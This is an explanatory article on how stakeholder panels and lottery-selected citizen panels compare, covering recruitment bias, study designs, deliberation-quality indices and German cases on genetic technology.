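# Stakeholder panels and randomly selected citizen panels: what the comparisons show

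## What stakeholder panels and citizen panels are, and how they can be compared

Public bodies, and lately AI companies, take outside advice from stakeholder panels and citizen panels. The members of a stakeholder panel speak for, or belong to, an interest group that the decision affects, such as an industry association, a patients' charity or a trade union. The members of a citizen panel have no organized role in the issue, and the organizers recruit them so that together they resemble the population. Choosing them by lottery, usually with some balancing by age, sex and region, is called sortition. A citizen panel that hears evidence, discusses it and gives a considered judgment is called a mini-public. Citizens' juries, citizens' assemblies and consensus conferences are all mini-publics. In a mixed panel, citizens decide together with stakeholders or politicians. The convenor is the body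 that sets up a panel, frames its question and receives its advice.

A convenor could ask either kind of panel how a city should cut its carbon emissions, and Edmonton, in Canada, put parts of that question to both. In June and November 2010, the city's environment office held three workshops for about 250 people from business, industry, environmental groups, Aboriginal organizations and other bodies, who judged how serious the city's problems were and named policy options worth exploring. The council then adopted a strategy that committed the city to carbon neutrality. In late 2012, a panel of 56 citizens met for six full days to learn about the climate and energy part of that strategy, set out their values and priorities, and make recommendations to the council. *Stakeholder and Citizen Roles in Public Deliberation* (Kahane, Loptson and colleagues, 2013) describes the case and examines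 why convenors choose one kind of participant over the other. Two of its authors had helped to convene the citizens' panel.

### How members get their seats

The convenor of a stakeholder panel usually draws up a list of organizations, and each one nominates a member. Kahane and colleagues point out that governments often already have such a list, which reflects past dealings and personal contacts. Asking the listed groups who else should come has limited effect, because they know the same people. In Alberta, Ducks Unlimited and the Pembina Institute regularly take the environmental seats. Government and industry regard both as reasonable partners, which can lead other environmental groups to regard them as co-opted.

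Under open application, the convenor advertises and chooses among the people who respond. This reaches people with a particular experience, such as carers or patients with one condition. It is a poor way to get a cross-section of the public, because most people who answer an advertisement about a wind farm, for example, already have views on wind farms.

Selecting a citizen panel by lottery does not fully prevent self-selection, because few of the people invited are willing to take part. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, explain that organizers first invite a random sample of the population, then form a pool of those willing to serve, and finally select a panel from that pool to meet quotas for traits such as age and sex. Typically only 2 to 5 percent of the people contacted are willing. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The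 Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, found a median of 4 percent across the 343 cases with usable figures in a database of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Organizers allow for this when deciding how many people to invite. For a German assembly of 160 people, described in Bürgerrat Demokratie's *How sortition works*, they assumed a cautious 3 percent and set out to draw 5,333 addresses.

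A hypothetical example shows how low acceptance can skew a panel toward people who care about its topic. Suppose a city has 100,000 adults, 20 percent of whom care a great deal about the topic, and organizers write to 10,000 adults at random to fill a 50-seat panel. About 2,000 letters reach people who care and 8,000 reach people who do not. If 12 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second accept, the pool contains 240 people who care and 160 who do not. Overall acceptance is 4 percent, the same as the median, but people who care make up 60 percent of the pool. The organizers then balance the panel by age, sex and region. If caring about the topic is unrelated to those traits, balancing does not correct the skew, and the panel will contain about 30 people who care, compared with 10 in a representative panel. Sending ten times as many letters would enlarge the pool without changing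 its proportions.

Flanigan and colleagues propose a correction, which is to favour volunteers of the sort who seldom volunteer. If person $i$ joins the pool with probability $q_i$ when invited, the organizers should pick her from the pool with a probability proportional to $1/q_i$. For $k$ seats this comes to

$$\frac{k\,(1/q_i)}{\sum_{j \in \text{pool}} 1/q_j}.$$

In the example the sum is 240/0.12 + 160/0.02 = 10,000. A volunteer who cares then has about a 4 percent chance of a seat, and one who does not has a 25 percent chance. The expected panel has 10 members who care and 40 who do not, and every adult in the city began with the same 1 in 2,000 chance of a seat. Nobody observes $q_i$, so the method estimates it by comparing the volunteers with survey data on the whole population. It can therefore correct only for traits that both sources record. If nobody asked the volunteers how much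 they care, the panel still has 30 members who care. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) also state in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* that when groups volunteer at different rates, making the panel representative conflicts with giving each individual an equal chance.

The traits that lead people to decline an invitation to a citizen panel may well affect the outcome. Spada and Peixoto cite interviews and other evidence from a 2017 study by Jacquet, in which people's reasons for declining included a dislike of public meetings, alienation from politics and the belief that such panels change nothing. Censuses don't record these attitudes, and some of them probably correlate with particular opinions.

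Real citizen panels are not always representative. *The use of citizens' juries in health policy decision-making* (Street, Duszynski and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 66 juries on health questions. The organizers of 50 had aimed for a representative group. Only 33 juries had their members described well enough to check for bias, and the reviewers judged nine of those unbiased, relying on the original researchers' word for six. Skewed juries generally over-represented women and people with more education and income. All nine unbiased juries balanced their members on a broad range of traits, contacted people directly by letter, telephone, doorstep visit or market research firm, and paid them substantially. One jury whose organizers drew names from the electoral register, balanced them only by area and paid nothing ended up with no young people. A "lottery-selected" panel can therefore still be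 unrepresentative, and a reader has to check who took part. Some organizers also deliberately excluded people with a stake in the topic, such as those with relevant jobs, experience of the disease or membership of a patient group. In one case they kept the topic secret until the day, which stops people from deciding whether to take part based on their interest in it, but not based on how much they like meetings.

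### Four people under one word

Kahane and colleagues use "stakeholder" only for representatives of formally constituted groups. Several Australian practitioners they consulted objected that every citizen has a stake in public decisions. In ordinary use, the word covers at least four kinds of people, and what is true of one kind may not be true of another.

| Participant | Example in a health decision | What ties the person to a position | Where a finding carries over |
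|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | Policy officer of a patients' charity | Has to answer to the organization | Others with a mandate: union officers, trade associations, campaign groups |
| Individual with a personal stake | Patient who would receive the treatment | Own health, home or money | Residents near a proposed site, workers in a threatened trade |
| Professional | Clinician who performs the treatment | Income, training and reputation | Other experts who earn a living from the activity under review |
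| Elected politician | Legislator with a seat on the panel | Voters and party, and perhaps a later vote on the advice | Other elected members; delegates only by analogy |

One person can fit two rows, like a clinician who chairs a professional association. The practical test is whether someone outside the panel can hold that person to a position. A delegate's refusal to change her position because her board would disown her is not evidence about patients who speak only for themselves. Likewise, Ireland's Constitutional Convention, which had 66 citizens and 33 politicians, is primarily evidence about politicians.

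The distinction also matters for claims about legitimacy. Loughborough University's *People are more likely to trust climate assemblies when those most affected* describes a survey that asked around 3,000 people in the UK how much authority climate assemblies should have. Some respondents read that a lottery would fill every seat, others that half the seats would go to the people most affected by climate change or climate policy, such as young people and energy workers. To the researchers' surprise, respondents saw the assembly with reserved seats as more legitimate. Those seats were for affected individuals, so the result does not show how the public would react to seats for energy companies or unions.

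### Four things to compare

Openness is the readiness to hear, take seriously and answer considerations that count against one's own interest or starting view. It differs from opinion change because a person can weigh an objection fairly and keep her view, or drop her view just to please the other panel members. Gross change is the share of members who change their minds, while net change is the shift in the panel's overall balance of opinion. If ten members of a panel of fifty move from opposition to support and ten others move from support to opposition, gross change is 40 percent and net change is zero. More change is not always better. Kahane and colleagues note that for a marginalized group, refusing to change its view can be a legitimate political position.

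Expertise covers the knowledge members bring to the panel and what they learn while serving on it. It includes technical facts, the history of a policy and first-hand experience, such as living with a disease. A member may have one kind of knowledge without another. For example, a patient may know more than anyone else on the panel about a treatment's side effects but nothing about its cost.

A panel is captured when a party with a stake in the outcome steers its conclusions through its membership, agenda, evidence, funding or drafting. Persuading a panel in open argument is not capture. This makes capture hard to identify from results, because a panel may side with an industry that had the better case. The usual advice is therefore to make public how the panel was set up and run. DemocracyNext, which publishes a guide to running assemblies, asks organizers in *Before the assembly* to publish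 the agendas, briefing documents, evidence, selection method and source of funding. Publishing these lets outsiders look for steering but does not prevent it.

### The case for each panel

The argument for including stakeholders is that they bring knowledge, commitment and political weight. Organizations can pay for research, remember how earlier attempts at a policy went, and keep a representative involved for years. Some can also block a decision they dislike or push through one they support, so an agreement that includes them is more likely to survive. Kahane and colleagues add that when a delegate changes position, the change may spread through the organization she represents. However, a delegate may not be free to change position, and she may bargain where the process calls for open reasoning. Wealthy or tightly united interests can also take part more easily than broad and divided ones.

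The argument for citizen panels is that their members are impartial and resemble the public. They have no constituency to satisfy, so they can accept whatever conclusion the arguments support. A varied group brings in experiences that no organization represents, and its conclusions give some indication of what the wider public might think after learning the same things. Citizens also tend to discuss the values behind a policy. But they can hold entrenched views too, men tend to speak more than women and carry more authority, and few members can keep working on the issue after the panel disbands.

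Both kinds of panel are vulnerable to capture, but for different reasons. A stakeholder delegate has a motive to slant the process, but also the training to notice when someone else is slanting it. A citizen usually lacks both the motive and the training, and depends on the materials, experts and procedure that the convenor supplies. Kahane and colleagues conclude that citizens may be easier to manipulate than a genuinely diverse group of stakeholders, though a convenor's contact list seldom guarantees such diversity.

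The authors based these claims on a literature search, processes they had run or studied, and a four-hour video workshop with practitioners and researchers in Canada and Australia. They call the analysis preliminary and did not measure how the two kinds of participant behave, so their arguments are best read as hypotheses to be tested.

### Research designs, from strongest to weakest

The strongest design is random assignment to differently composed groups. Researchers recruit citizens first, then randomly assign them to groups with or without stakeholders or politicians. The citizens in the two conditions are therefore alike on average, and a later difference between them comes from who else was in their group, provided that facilitation, evidence and time were the same. Researchers cannot randomly assign someone to be an organization's delegate, however, so this design can show how the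 presence of partisans affects citizens, but much less about how partisans and citizens differ. The number of groups matters as well as the number of people, because members influence one another. Spada and Peixoto compare a mini-public to one cluster in a trial, since a single panel is in effect a single observation, however many people sit on it. Experimental groups also tend to meet briefly and decide nothing, which may make everyone more relaxed than they would be with money at stake.

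Another way to compare the two is to run separate panels on the same question, one of delegates and one of citizens, ideally in the same month, with the same briefing and equally skilled facilitators. This holds the topic constant and lets the citizens reach their conclusion without stakeholders present. However, delegates are likely to be better educated and more used to meetings, so a difference in the quality of argument may reflect practice rather than their stake in the issue. With only one panel of each kind, differences may also be due to chance. Spada and Peixoto calculate that if 60 percent of a population favours a policy, random panels of 40 will start with anywhere from 45 to 75 percent in favour. Discussion then adds further variation between panels.

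Panels on the same subject can have different tasks. In 2001 and 2002 the Romanow Commission on the future of Canadian health care held twelve one-day sessions with unaffiliated citizens, as well as a forum for Aboriginal leaders, community representatives and people from the Aboriginal health system. Aboriginal health was largely missing from the citizens' sessions, but the commission had set up the forum specifically to discuss that subject, so the gap is not clear evidence that citizen panels overlook it.

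A mixed panel removes several of these problems. Everyone has the same topic, timetable, facilitator and evidence, so researchers can compare how citizens and partisans speak and how far each group's views move. But the two groups are no longer independent. If the citizens shift towards the politicians, good arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have deferred to confident speakers, and there is no citizens-only group to show where they would have ended up otherwise. Mixed panels also seem to have been rare, as Kahane and colleagues struggled to find deliberative processes that intentionally combined organized groups with unaffiliated citizens.

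Comparing unlike processes is the weakest design and the easiest to carry out. A study might compare a committee of industry delegates that negotiated a rule over a year with a citizens' jury that spent a weekend on a question of medical ethics. Topic, time, facilitation and evidence all differ, and any of them could explain why one group seemed more open. Even processes called juries differ widely from one another. Among the health juries that Street and colleagues reviewed, almost two-thirds lasted one or two days, although the original model called for four or five. Some heard expert witnesses, while others worked through a printed workbook. The facilitator's job also varied, with one asked to keep the discussion on topic and another to draft a proposal for common ground.

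Differences in authority also confound the comparison. Citizens' juries are mostly advisory, according to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation. In the health review, only three of 28 studies mentioned a decision-making body that had committed to considering the recommendations. Delegates whose organizations will have to follow the text have reason to fight over each clause, while jurors whose report may be ignored can make concessions more easily. The same jurors might behave quite differently with a binding vote.

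Convenors also tend to match the type of panel to the topic, choosing organizations for narrow, technical or long-running work and citizens for visible choices about values. Edmonton followed much the same pattern. Stakeholders mapped problems and options in 2010, and citizens weighed values and recommendations two years later, after the council had fixed the goal. If the citizens sounded more high-minded than the stakeholders, the difference in tasks alone might explain it.

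## How opinion change and quality of discussion are measured

Researchers usually measure opinion change by giving panel members the same questionnaire before the first session and after the last. They assess the quality of discussion either by coding what people said or by looking for patterns in the questionnaire answers. Any of these methods can make citizens look more or less open than stakeholders for reasons that have little to do with openness.

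### Before-and-after surveys

Suppose 100 people join a panel on whether to close a city street to cars. At first, 52 support the closure and 48 oppose it. Over a weekend of discussion, 18 supporters and 20 opponents switch sides, leaving 54 in favour. The net change is two percentage points, which a newspaper might report as no effect. The gross change, which counts everyone who switched, is 38 percent. To measure it, a researcher has to match each member's questionnaires from before and after the discussion, because two anonymous polls would show only the net change.

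The 38 percent figure also overstates how much the panel changed people's opinions. People often answer the same question differently on different days, especially if they have given it little thought. Suppose the researchers had also surveyed 100 similar people who stayed at home, and 25 of them had switched sides between the two dates. Only about 13 of the panel's 38 switches would then exceed what repeated questioning produces. A control group like this also captures the effect of outside events that could change everybody's opinion, such as a fatal accident on the street that week.

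Starting positions also affect how much change a study measures. On a scale from 0 to 10, a member who begins at 9 can become only one point more favourable, which researchers call a ceiling effect. A member who begins at 10 can only move towards the middle. Some people mark 10 partly by chance, because of a mood or a news story, and will mark 8 or 9 next time whether or not they talk to anyone, which is called regression to the mean. Delegates of campaign groups probably start nearer the ends of the scale than citizens do, so a study without a control group could find that the delegates moderated more even if neither group had learned anything.

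### Two experiments with control groups

A before-and-after survey of a citizen panel cannot separate the effect of the information members receive from the effect of discussing it. Researchers tried to separate the two in We the Citizens, a trial citizens' assembly held in Ireland in 2011. *Does talking matter?* reports that they surveyed the members before and after, along with comparison groups, one of which received the same information but did not discuss it. They found that discussion had a separate effect. The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that chance alone did not decide who was in which group. People who agree to attend an assembly may be more willing to reconsider their views than people who agree only to read.

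In September 2019, organizers brought 526 registered American voters from a national random sample to Dallas for a long weekend called America in One Room. The event was a Deliberative Poll, a kind of mini-public in which members read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with a moderator and question experts who disagree with one another. Members then fill in a confidential questionnaire, without voting or writing joint recommendations. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) compared the participants with 844 voters who answered essentially the same questionnaire but had no briefing or organized discussion.

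The voters rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10. On 26 of them, at least 15 percent of Democrats started at one end of the scale and at least 15 percent of Republicans at the other. The parties' averages moved closer on 22 of the 26. Compared with the control group, polarization fell significantly on 20 proposals, including one that both parties ended up favouring. Which party moved more depended on the subject. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent. Among Democrats, support for a 15-dollar minimum wage fell from 82 to 59 percent, and for giving every newborn child a government bond from 62 to 21 percent. Each party's average rating of its feelings towards the other also rose, from about 20 to about 34 on a 100-point "thermometer", while the control group's ratings hardly changed.

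These figures need the corrections described above. On the proposal to keep protecting immigrants whose parents had brought them into the country illegally as children, Republican support rose by 1.47 points and Democratic support by 0.51. The Republican rise was about three times as large, but this doesn't show that Republicans were more open, because Democrats started at 8.74 and had only 1.26 points left on the scale. Democrats covered 40 percent of the distance to the top of the scale, and Republicans covered 27 percent.

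Fishkin and colleagues also report that the voters who started at 0 or 10 moved towards the middle on all 26 proposals, but voters at the ends of the scale can only stay where they are or move inwards. On the bond for newborns, the Republican average fell from 2.68 to 1.35, so Republicans as a whole became more opposed. Yet those who had started at 0 rose to 0.39 and therefore count as having moderated. The comparison with the control group is better evidence, because people there who started at the ends would have drifted inwards too, and the difference was still significant on all 26 proposals. Similarly, the ten Republicans with the most extreme answers warmed most towards Democrats, from 5 to 29, but they had almost no room to cool.

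The experiment shows that people with strong party loyalties can revise their views, at least for a while. Fishkin and colleagues mention that some effects later faded. The experiment does not show that delegates would do the same, because the questionnaires in Dallas were confidential and nobody had to explain a changed answer to a party.

A change of mind does not show that the discussion was good. People can move because the rest of the group leaned one way, because a confident speaker intimidated them or because the briefing was slanted. When participants in Dallas discussed refugees, Democrats became more opposed to cutting admissions, and the gap between the parties narrowed only because Republicans moved further in the same direction. An opinion survey cannot show whether good arguments or slanted briefing materials caused these shifts, although an advisory committee with opposing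 views had vetted the materials.

### Coding what people say

The best-known measure of discussion quality is the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 to study parliamentary debates. Coders read a transcript and grade each speech. Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, lists five dimensions of the index: participation, level of justification, content of justification, respect and constructive politics.

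Here is an invented speech from the panel on the street closure: "I have a shop on this street and I'd lose customers, so I came here to oppose this. But the nurse is right that ambulances get stuck, and that matters more than my trade. Could we close it from seven to ten, when traffic is worst, and take deliveries after that?"

| Dimension | What the coder looks for | This speech |
|---|---|---|
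| Participation | Whether the speaker can speak freely | He finishes without interruption |
| Level of justification | Whether reasons support the demand | He links the hours to the traffic and the ambulances |
| Content of justification | Whether the reasons concern one group or the common good | He starts with his own trade and moves to everyone's safety |
| Respect | How the speaker treats other people and their arguments | He takes up an opposing argument and grants its weight |
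| Constructive politics | Whether the speaker only defends a position or looks for agreement | He proposes a compromise |

A speaker who says only that a closure would hurt traders will score poorly on an index that rewards appeals to the common good. He might be right, though, and if he is a delegate, the traders' association may have sent him to say exactly that, so he loses points for doing part of his job. An experienced lobbyist, meanwhile, knows how to praise an objection before setting it aside, and the coder has only the words to go on.

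Researchers have applied the index to politicians and to citizens, and Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) review some of the results in *How Deliberation Happens*. In legislatures, the characteristics of the issue predict the score well. At Europolis, a Europe-wide Deliberative Poll, the least privileged participants, especially less educated people from the European periphery, were the least skilled at deliberating. But participants who gave sophisticated justifications also listened respectfully, and seemed as open-minded as those who expressed themselves less well. So a gap in scores between politicians and citizens could come from the topic or from schooling, and a fair comparison would report justification and respect separately.

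### The Deliberative Reason Index

Niemeyer and colleagues object that the Discourse Quality Index measures good procedure and cannot show whether people weighed the relevant considerations. It also grades individuals and adds up the grades. Their alternative, the Deliberative Reason Index, uses only questionnaire answers and compares members with one another. The idea is that two people should agree on what to do to roughly the same degree that they agree in their views of the issue.

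Before and after the discussion, each member privately sorts about 20 to 40 statements about facts, values and experiences, which the researchers call considerations, from "most agree" to "most disagree". Each member also ranks a short list of policy options. For every pair of members, the researchers calculate two correlations, one between how they sorted the considerations and one between how they ranked the options. Each correlation runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for opposite ones. The difference between the two correlations shows how far the pair is from being consistent.

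Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, writes the group's score as

$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left|\rho_C - \rho_P\right|,$$

where $\rho_C$ is a pair's correlation on considerations, $\rho_P$ is its correlation on preferences among the options, and $n_p$ is the number of pairs. A group of 12 has 66 pairs. If every pair is perfectly consistent the score is 1, and if the average gap is 0.5 the score is 0.

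The forums Niemeyer and colleagues studied included a citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, on the future of a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. Suppose two of its members, Anna and Ben, sort statements about the forest and the road, with only five statements to keep the arithmetic short. Ben's order is the same as Anna's except that he swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth, so their correlation on considerations is 0.8. The five options below are roughly those the jury considered, but the rankings are invented.

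| Option | Anna | Ben before | Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the road and restore the land | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Stabilize the worst spots | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Leave it as a four-wheel-drive track | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Upgrade it to a dirt road for ordinary cars | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Surface it with bitumen | 5 | 4 | 5 |

For five items, the correlation is 1 minus one-twentieth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. Before the discussion that sum is 16 + 0 + 0 + 9 + 1 = 26, so the correlation on preferences is −0.3. Anna and Ben worry about the same things and want different things done. The gap is 1.1, and the pair's score is 1 − 2 × 1.1 = −1.2. Afterwards the sum of squares is 2, the correlation is 0.9 and the gap is 0.1, so the score rises to 0.8. (Flechtner gives the range of the index as −1 to 1, but the formula allows values as low as −3. Niemeyer and colleagues put the usual working range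 for groups at 0 to 1.)

Anna and Ben end up in agreement, but a high score doesn't require that. A pair with correlations of −0.5 on considerations and −0.4 on preferences would also score 0.8, because they disagree about the road roughly as much as their views of the forest would suggest. This makes the index attractive for comparing stakeholders with citizens, since participants can score well without conceding anything.

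### Results from nineteen forums

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 forums, using complete answers from 387 of the 722 participants. It rose in 16 of them. The average rise was about 0.11, and the largest was in the 12-member Queensland jury, from −0.07 to 0.49. Only three of the forums had a control group. In Uppsala Speaks, a Swedish study, two deliberating groups gained 0.19 and 0.24 while the control group fell by 0.12. In an Australian citizens' jury on genome editing, the jurors gained 0.13 and the controls 0.02. For the other forums, the rise could include changes that would have happened without deliberation.

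Group building, the early work a forum does to help strangers reason together as a group, best explained the variation in scores. At the lowest of five levels, members barely meet before the information starts. At the fourth, they work out their own rules for the discussion, and at the fifth they also practise techniques such as mindfulness. Each higher level was associated with a score about 0.08 higher. Age, sex and education made little difference, and longer forums did no better, though none lasted more than four days. Group building helped most on complex issues, where the prospect of influencing policy was associated with lower scores.

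Niemeyer and colleagues suspect strategic behaviour. In one climate forum, the firmest sceptics argued strategically while decision-makers were in the room and left once they realized they would not prevail. The score improved after they left. That fits the theory, but it also means that a panel's score can rise because dissenters leave. The statistical model behind these findings covers only 16 forums, a small number for testing four features of design and topic and their interactions.

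Two of the 19 forums were for stakeholders, and each was paired with a citizen forum on the same subject. One pair was part of the Forest ERA project. The other, in Western Australia, dealt with biobanks, which store human tissue and data for research.

| Group | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest ERA, citizens | 12 of 12 | 0.36 | 0.50 | +0.13 |
| Forest ERA, stakeholders | 12 of 86 | 0.41 | 0.48 | +0.08 |
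| Biobank, citizens | 10 of 15 | 0.21 | 0.50 | +0.29 |
| Biobank, stakeholders | 16 of 26 | 0.33 | 0.27 | −0.07 |

Rounding explains the small mismatches. Both citizen groups improved by a statistically significant amount, and neither stakeholder group did. Niemeyer and colleagues say, "very provisionally", that this points to better reasoning by citizens. The forest pair is weak evidence because the citizens had one more level of group building, which by the study's own estimate could account for the whole difference, and because the stakeholder figures come from 12 people out of 86. The biobank comparison is stronger evidence because its groups match in group building, complexity and length, but it covers 26 people, and the citizens started lower and so had more room to improve.

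Even if the biobank result is real, it could mean either that the stakeholders reasoned less well together or that some of them came to share the others' view of the issue but kept ranking the options as their organizations wanted. The second would lower the score in the same way as Anna and Ben's first answers do. Niemeyer and colleagues themselves note that strong sectional commitments can push the index towards zero. The difference matters to a convenor because better facilitation is unlikely to fix the second problem, which comes from the stakeholders' mandates.

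### Weaknesses and recent uses of the index

The index measures consistency, so a group can score high even if it is wrong or has been captured by an outside interest. If a one-sided briefing persuaded everyone about both the considerations and the options, the score would rise. Niemeyer and colleagues accept that an expert's framing could have this effect, though they found no sign of it in their forums and think it unlikely where members hear diverse views.

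Results also depend heavily on which statements the researchers choose. Scores are strictly comparable only when groups answer the same questionnaire, which is a reason to trust comparisons within a topic more than a general ranking of forums. According to Flechtner's 2025 thesis, researchers traditionally draw statements from long interviews and large surveys of the media, which is slow, limits the range of views and follows no standard procedure. To speed up the work, Flechtner used language models to draft statements from news articles for a Swiss citizens' assembly on health costs, the Bevölkerungsrat 2025, and checked the method against a survey that people had written for an earlier assembly on food policy. The method covers far more text than a few analysts could read, but it may miss considerations that journalists rarely report, such as what living with a particular illness is like.

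The calculation is now easy to automate. *Package {deliberr}*, the manual for a free software package, describes a function that takes the survey answers and returns both correlations for every pair, along with the pair's distance from perfect consistency. Scoring transcripts is harder to automate. A system called AQuA scores speeches along the lines of the Discourse Quality Index, using models that its developers trained on human coding and checked against it. It can score far more discussion than people could read, but the scores still describe only how people talk.

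Flechtner's 2026 paper shows that good discussion can produce little gain in shared reasoning. It draws on 1,980 discussions, each among five language-model agents, on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents matched human groups on the quality of their discourse, but their gains on the Deliberative Reason Index were small and came mostly on the more tractable questions. They also began with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. Five identical agents would score a perfect 1 on the index before anyone spoke, because their considerations and preferences would match exactly. Flechtner therefore measures separately how far apart the members' answers are at the start. Human panels need the same check, since like-minded citizens could outscore opponents without having worked to understand one another.

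## Germany: a citizens' conference and a stakeholder dialogue on genetic technology

The suspicion that a mandate keeps delegates from reasoning freely predates the biobank study. In *Turning up the Heat*, Hendriks, Dryzek and Hunold (2007) used German cases to compare forums of partisans, such as stakeholders, with forums of non-partisans, such as lay citizens. They found that citizens' juries and consensus conferences did well on deliberative capacity but could fall short on legitimacy and political impact. Partisan forums also had serious problems with legitimacy and impact, which was unexpected because their members bring followers and political weight.

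Germany held a forum of each kind on genetic technology, one straight after the other.

| | Citizens' conference, Dresden | Dialogue on genetic engineering in farming |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Genetic testing of people and embryos, and stem cell research | Genetically modified crops and food |
| Convenor | German Hygiene Museum, on the initiative of the research ministry | Ministry for consumer protection, food and agriculture |
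| Members | 19 citizens | Representatives of social groups and affected associations |
| Timing | Autumn 2001 | December 2001 to September 2002 |
| Product | A joint statement by the citizens | A summary of each stage and a final report that included minority positions |

The Dresden organizers copied the Danish consensus conference, in which a lay panel questions experts and then writes its own conclusions. According to the project announcement, the Deutsches Hygiene-Museum's *Bürgerkonferenz Streitfall Gendiagnostik* (2001), panel members would prepare over two weekends, debate with experts in public for two days and present their paper two days later.

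Participedia's *Consensus Conference on Genetic Diagnosis (Dresden, Germany)* reports that the organizers drew 10,000 addresses from the population registers of 40 cities and that about 300 people, or 3 percent, expressed interest. They sorted these volunteers into 20 groups by sex, age and employment, and visitors to the museum picked one name from each group. This made the panel varied but not proportionate, so a majority on the panel was a poor estimate of a majority in Germany. For example, jobless women aged 16 to 30 got one seat, the same as working women aged 31 to 60, who are far more numerous.

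### Deliberative capacity

A forum has deliberative capacity if its members can listen, weigh reasons and reconsider. The Dresden panel's conclusions suggest that its members weighed reasons. They accepted preventive genetic testing under strict privacy conditions, but most rejected stem cell research and preimplantation diagnosis, the testing of embryos before transfer to the womb. Members who simply liked or feared genetics would probably have treated all three alike.

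The Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research evaluated the conference by surveying the citizens and a comparison group before and after it. In a talk on the evaluation, *Der unterschätzte Bürger*, Zimmer (2002) contrasted the belief that more knowledge brings more acceptance with a process in which people form more nuanced opinions and may end up for or against. The Dresden verdict fits the second description. The evaluators also compared the panel's public vote on embryo testing with its members' survey answers, a useful check because a member may publicly go along with a conclusion she privately rejects.

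Dropout weakened the comparison group, which shrank from 69 people before the conference to 37 afterwards on the measure of knowledge about genetic testing. If those who lost interest in the subject also stopped answering, the remaining 37 would look better informed than the original group even if nobody had learned anything. The evaluation also covered only the citizens' conference, so it cannot show that delegates would have learned or reconsidered less.

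Hendriks had earlier given reasons to expect a difference in *Institutions of Deliberative Democratic Processes and Interest Groups* (2002). She argues that advisory committees and stakeholder roundtables tend to become contests between experts and counter-experts, where members dispute technical evidence without examining the values behind it. A citizen panel can ask in ordinary language what a scientific claim assumes.

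A presentation to the farming dialogue shows what such a question might uncover. Schiemann (2002), in *Profil einer gentechnikfreien Produktion & Separierung von Produktion und Produkten*, told participants that growing modified, conventional and organic crops side by side was both possible and necessary. Schiemann, from a federal agricultural research centre, cited trials of cross-pollination in rapeseed and maize, computer models and several scientific opinions. Such evidence can show that coexistence is possible, but whether it is necessary depends on what sort of farming people want.

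### Legitimacy

External legitimacy is acceptance by people who did not take part. The Dresden citizens did not represent voters or an organization's members, and they took part because a museum had written to them. Bogner (2012) discusses this "invited participation", in which outsiders, rather than the concerned citizens, start and organize public engagement. People who had campaigned on genetic testing for years had little reason to regard 19 newcomers as speaking for them.

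Critics could also have suspected the sponsors of pushing the panel to accept new technology, because the research ministry and a science foundation paid for the conference and the research minister was its patron. But the museum had appointed an independent advisory board, and most of the panel rejected stem cell research anyway. This is evidence against steering in favour of research, though it does not rule out subtler influence through the choice of experts or questions.

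A stakeholder forum has standing with its member organizations. But Hendriks points out that advisory committees can become networks of insiders who disagree about policy yet share privileged access to the state. Groups that were not included, and citizens whom no group represents, may see an agreement among insiders as a private deal. Disagreement among members also causes problems. The farming dialogue's report included minority positions, which is more honest than a forced consensus, but an association that has recorded its dissent has no obligation to defend the rest of the report.

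### Political impact

The Dresden citizens presented their report to elected representatives and expert bodies. According to Participedia, its effect on policy is unknown but probably minimal. Less than six months later, in May 2002, a parliamentary commission took a similar position on privacy. It called for extensive legislation and an explicit ban on predictive tests without the patient's consent, according to DRZE's *Political initiatives for legislation on genetic diagnostics*. The citizens' report may have reinforced the commission's view, but data protection officers had made the same demand, so the commission could well have reached that view without the report.

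The farming dialogue seemed better placed to influence policy. It lasted ten months, included organizations that could campaign for its conclusions, and reported to a ministry directly responsible for the subject. But when the government later drafted a new genetic engineering act, it was responding mainly to the European Union. Gen-ethisches Netzwerk's *Das neue Gentechnikgesetz* explains that Germany had to adopt an EU directive on releasing modified organisms, and that the European Commission had already begun proceedings against it for being late. Camps within the government were still fighting over liability and monitoring. The dialogue may have informed their arguments, but it had not produced a settlement that the government could write into law.

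This helps explain why a stakeholder forum can disappoint. Its members have influence, but they can also use it outside the forum. An association that loses a point in the dialogue can take it to a friendly minister or to Brussels, and one that gains a concession cannot count on the other side to honour it.

### Why a mandate leaves less room to move

Hendriks, drawing on the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, argues that representatives in adversarial forums are unlikely to depart from what she calls "the" policy position of their group. Suppose the delegate of an organic farmers' association hears convincing evidence that pollen from modified maize travels less far than she had thought. She may well believe it, but if she says that a narrower buffer between fields would be enough, her opponents can quote her and her members may replace her. It is safer for her to question the study or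 say that she must consult her board. A citizen who hears the same evidence doesn't face these risks and can admit that she hadn't known it.

The argument is stronger for positions than for beliefs. *Institutional determinants of deliberative interaction* (Landwehr and Holzinger, 2010) divides a policy preference into beliefs about what an option would achieve and judgments about what is desirable. The delegate in the example changed a belief but kept her aim. An observer who recorded only her stated position would miss the change and count her as less open than she is.

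Landwehr and Holzinger also offer a rival explanation, which emphasizes the forum more than its participants. They ask whether interaction is "discursive" (public in principle and conducted as a dialogue) and whether it is "coordinative" (participants are under pressure to reach a joint result).

| | Pressure to reach a joint result | Little such pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Public dialogue | Deliberation | Discussion |
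| Not both public and a dialogue | Bargaining | Debate |

They expect preferences to change most readily in deliberation and least readily in debate, where speakers deliver monologues to defend or attack a decision that a majority has already made. Bargainers may reach agreement, but usually by trading concessions without changing their preferences. On this view, citizens would also harden their positions if an organizer seated them on opposing benches and had them give five-minute speeches, and delegates might become more flexible if they had to produce a joint text.

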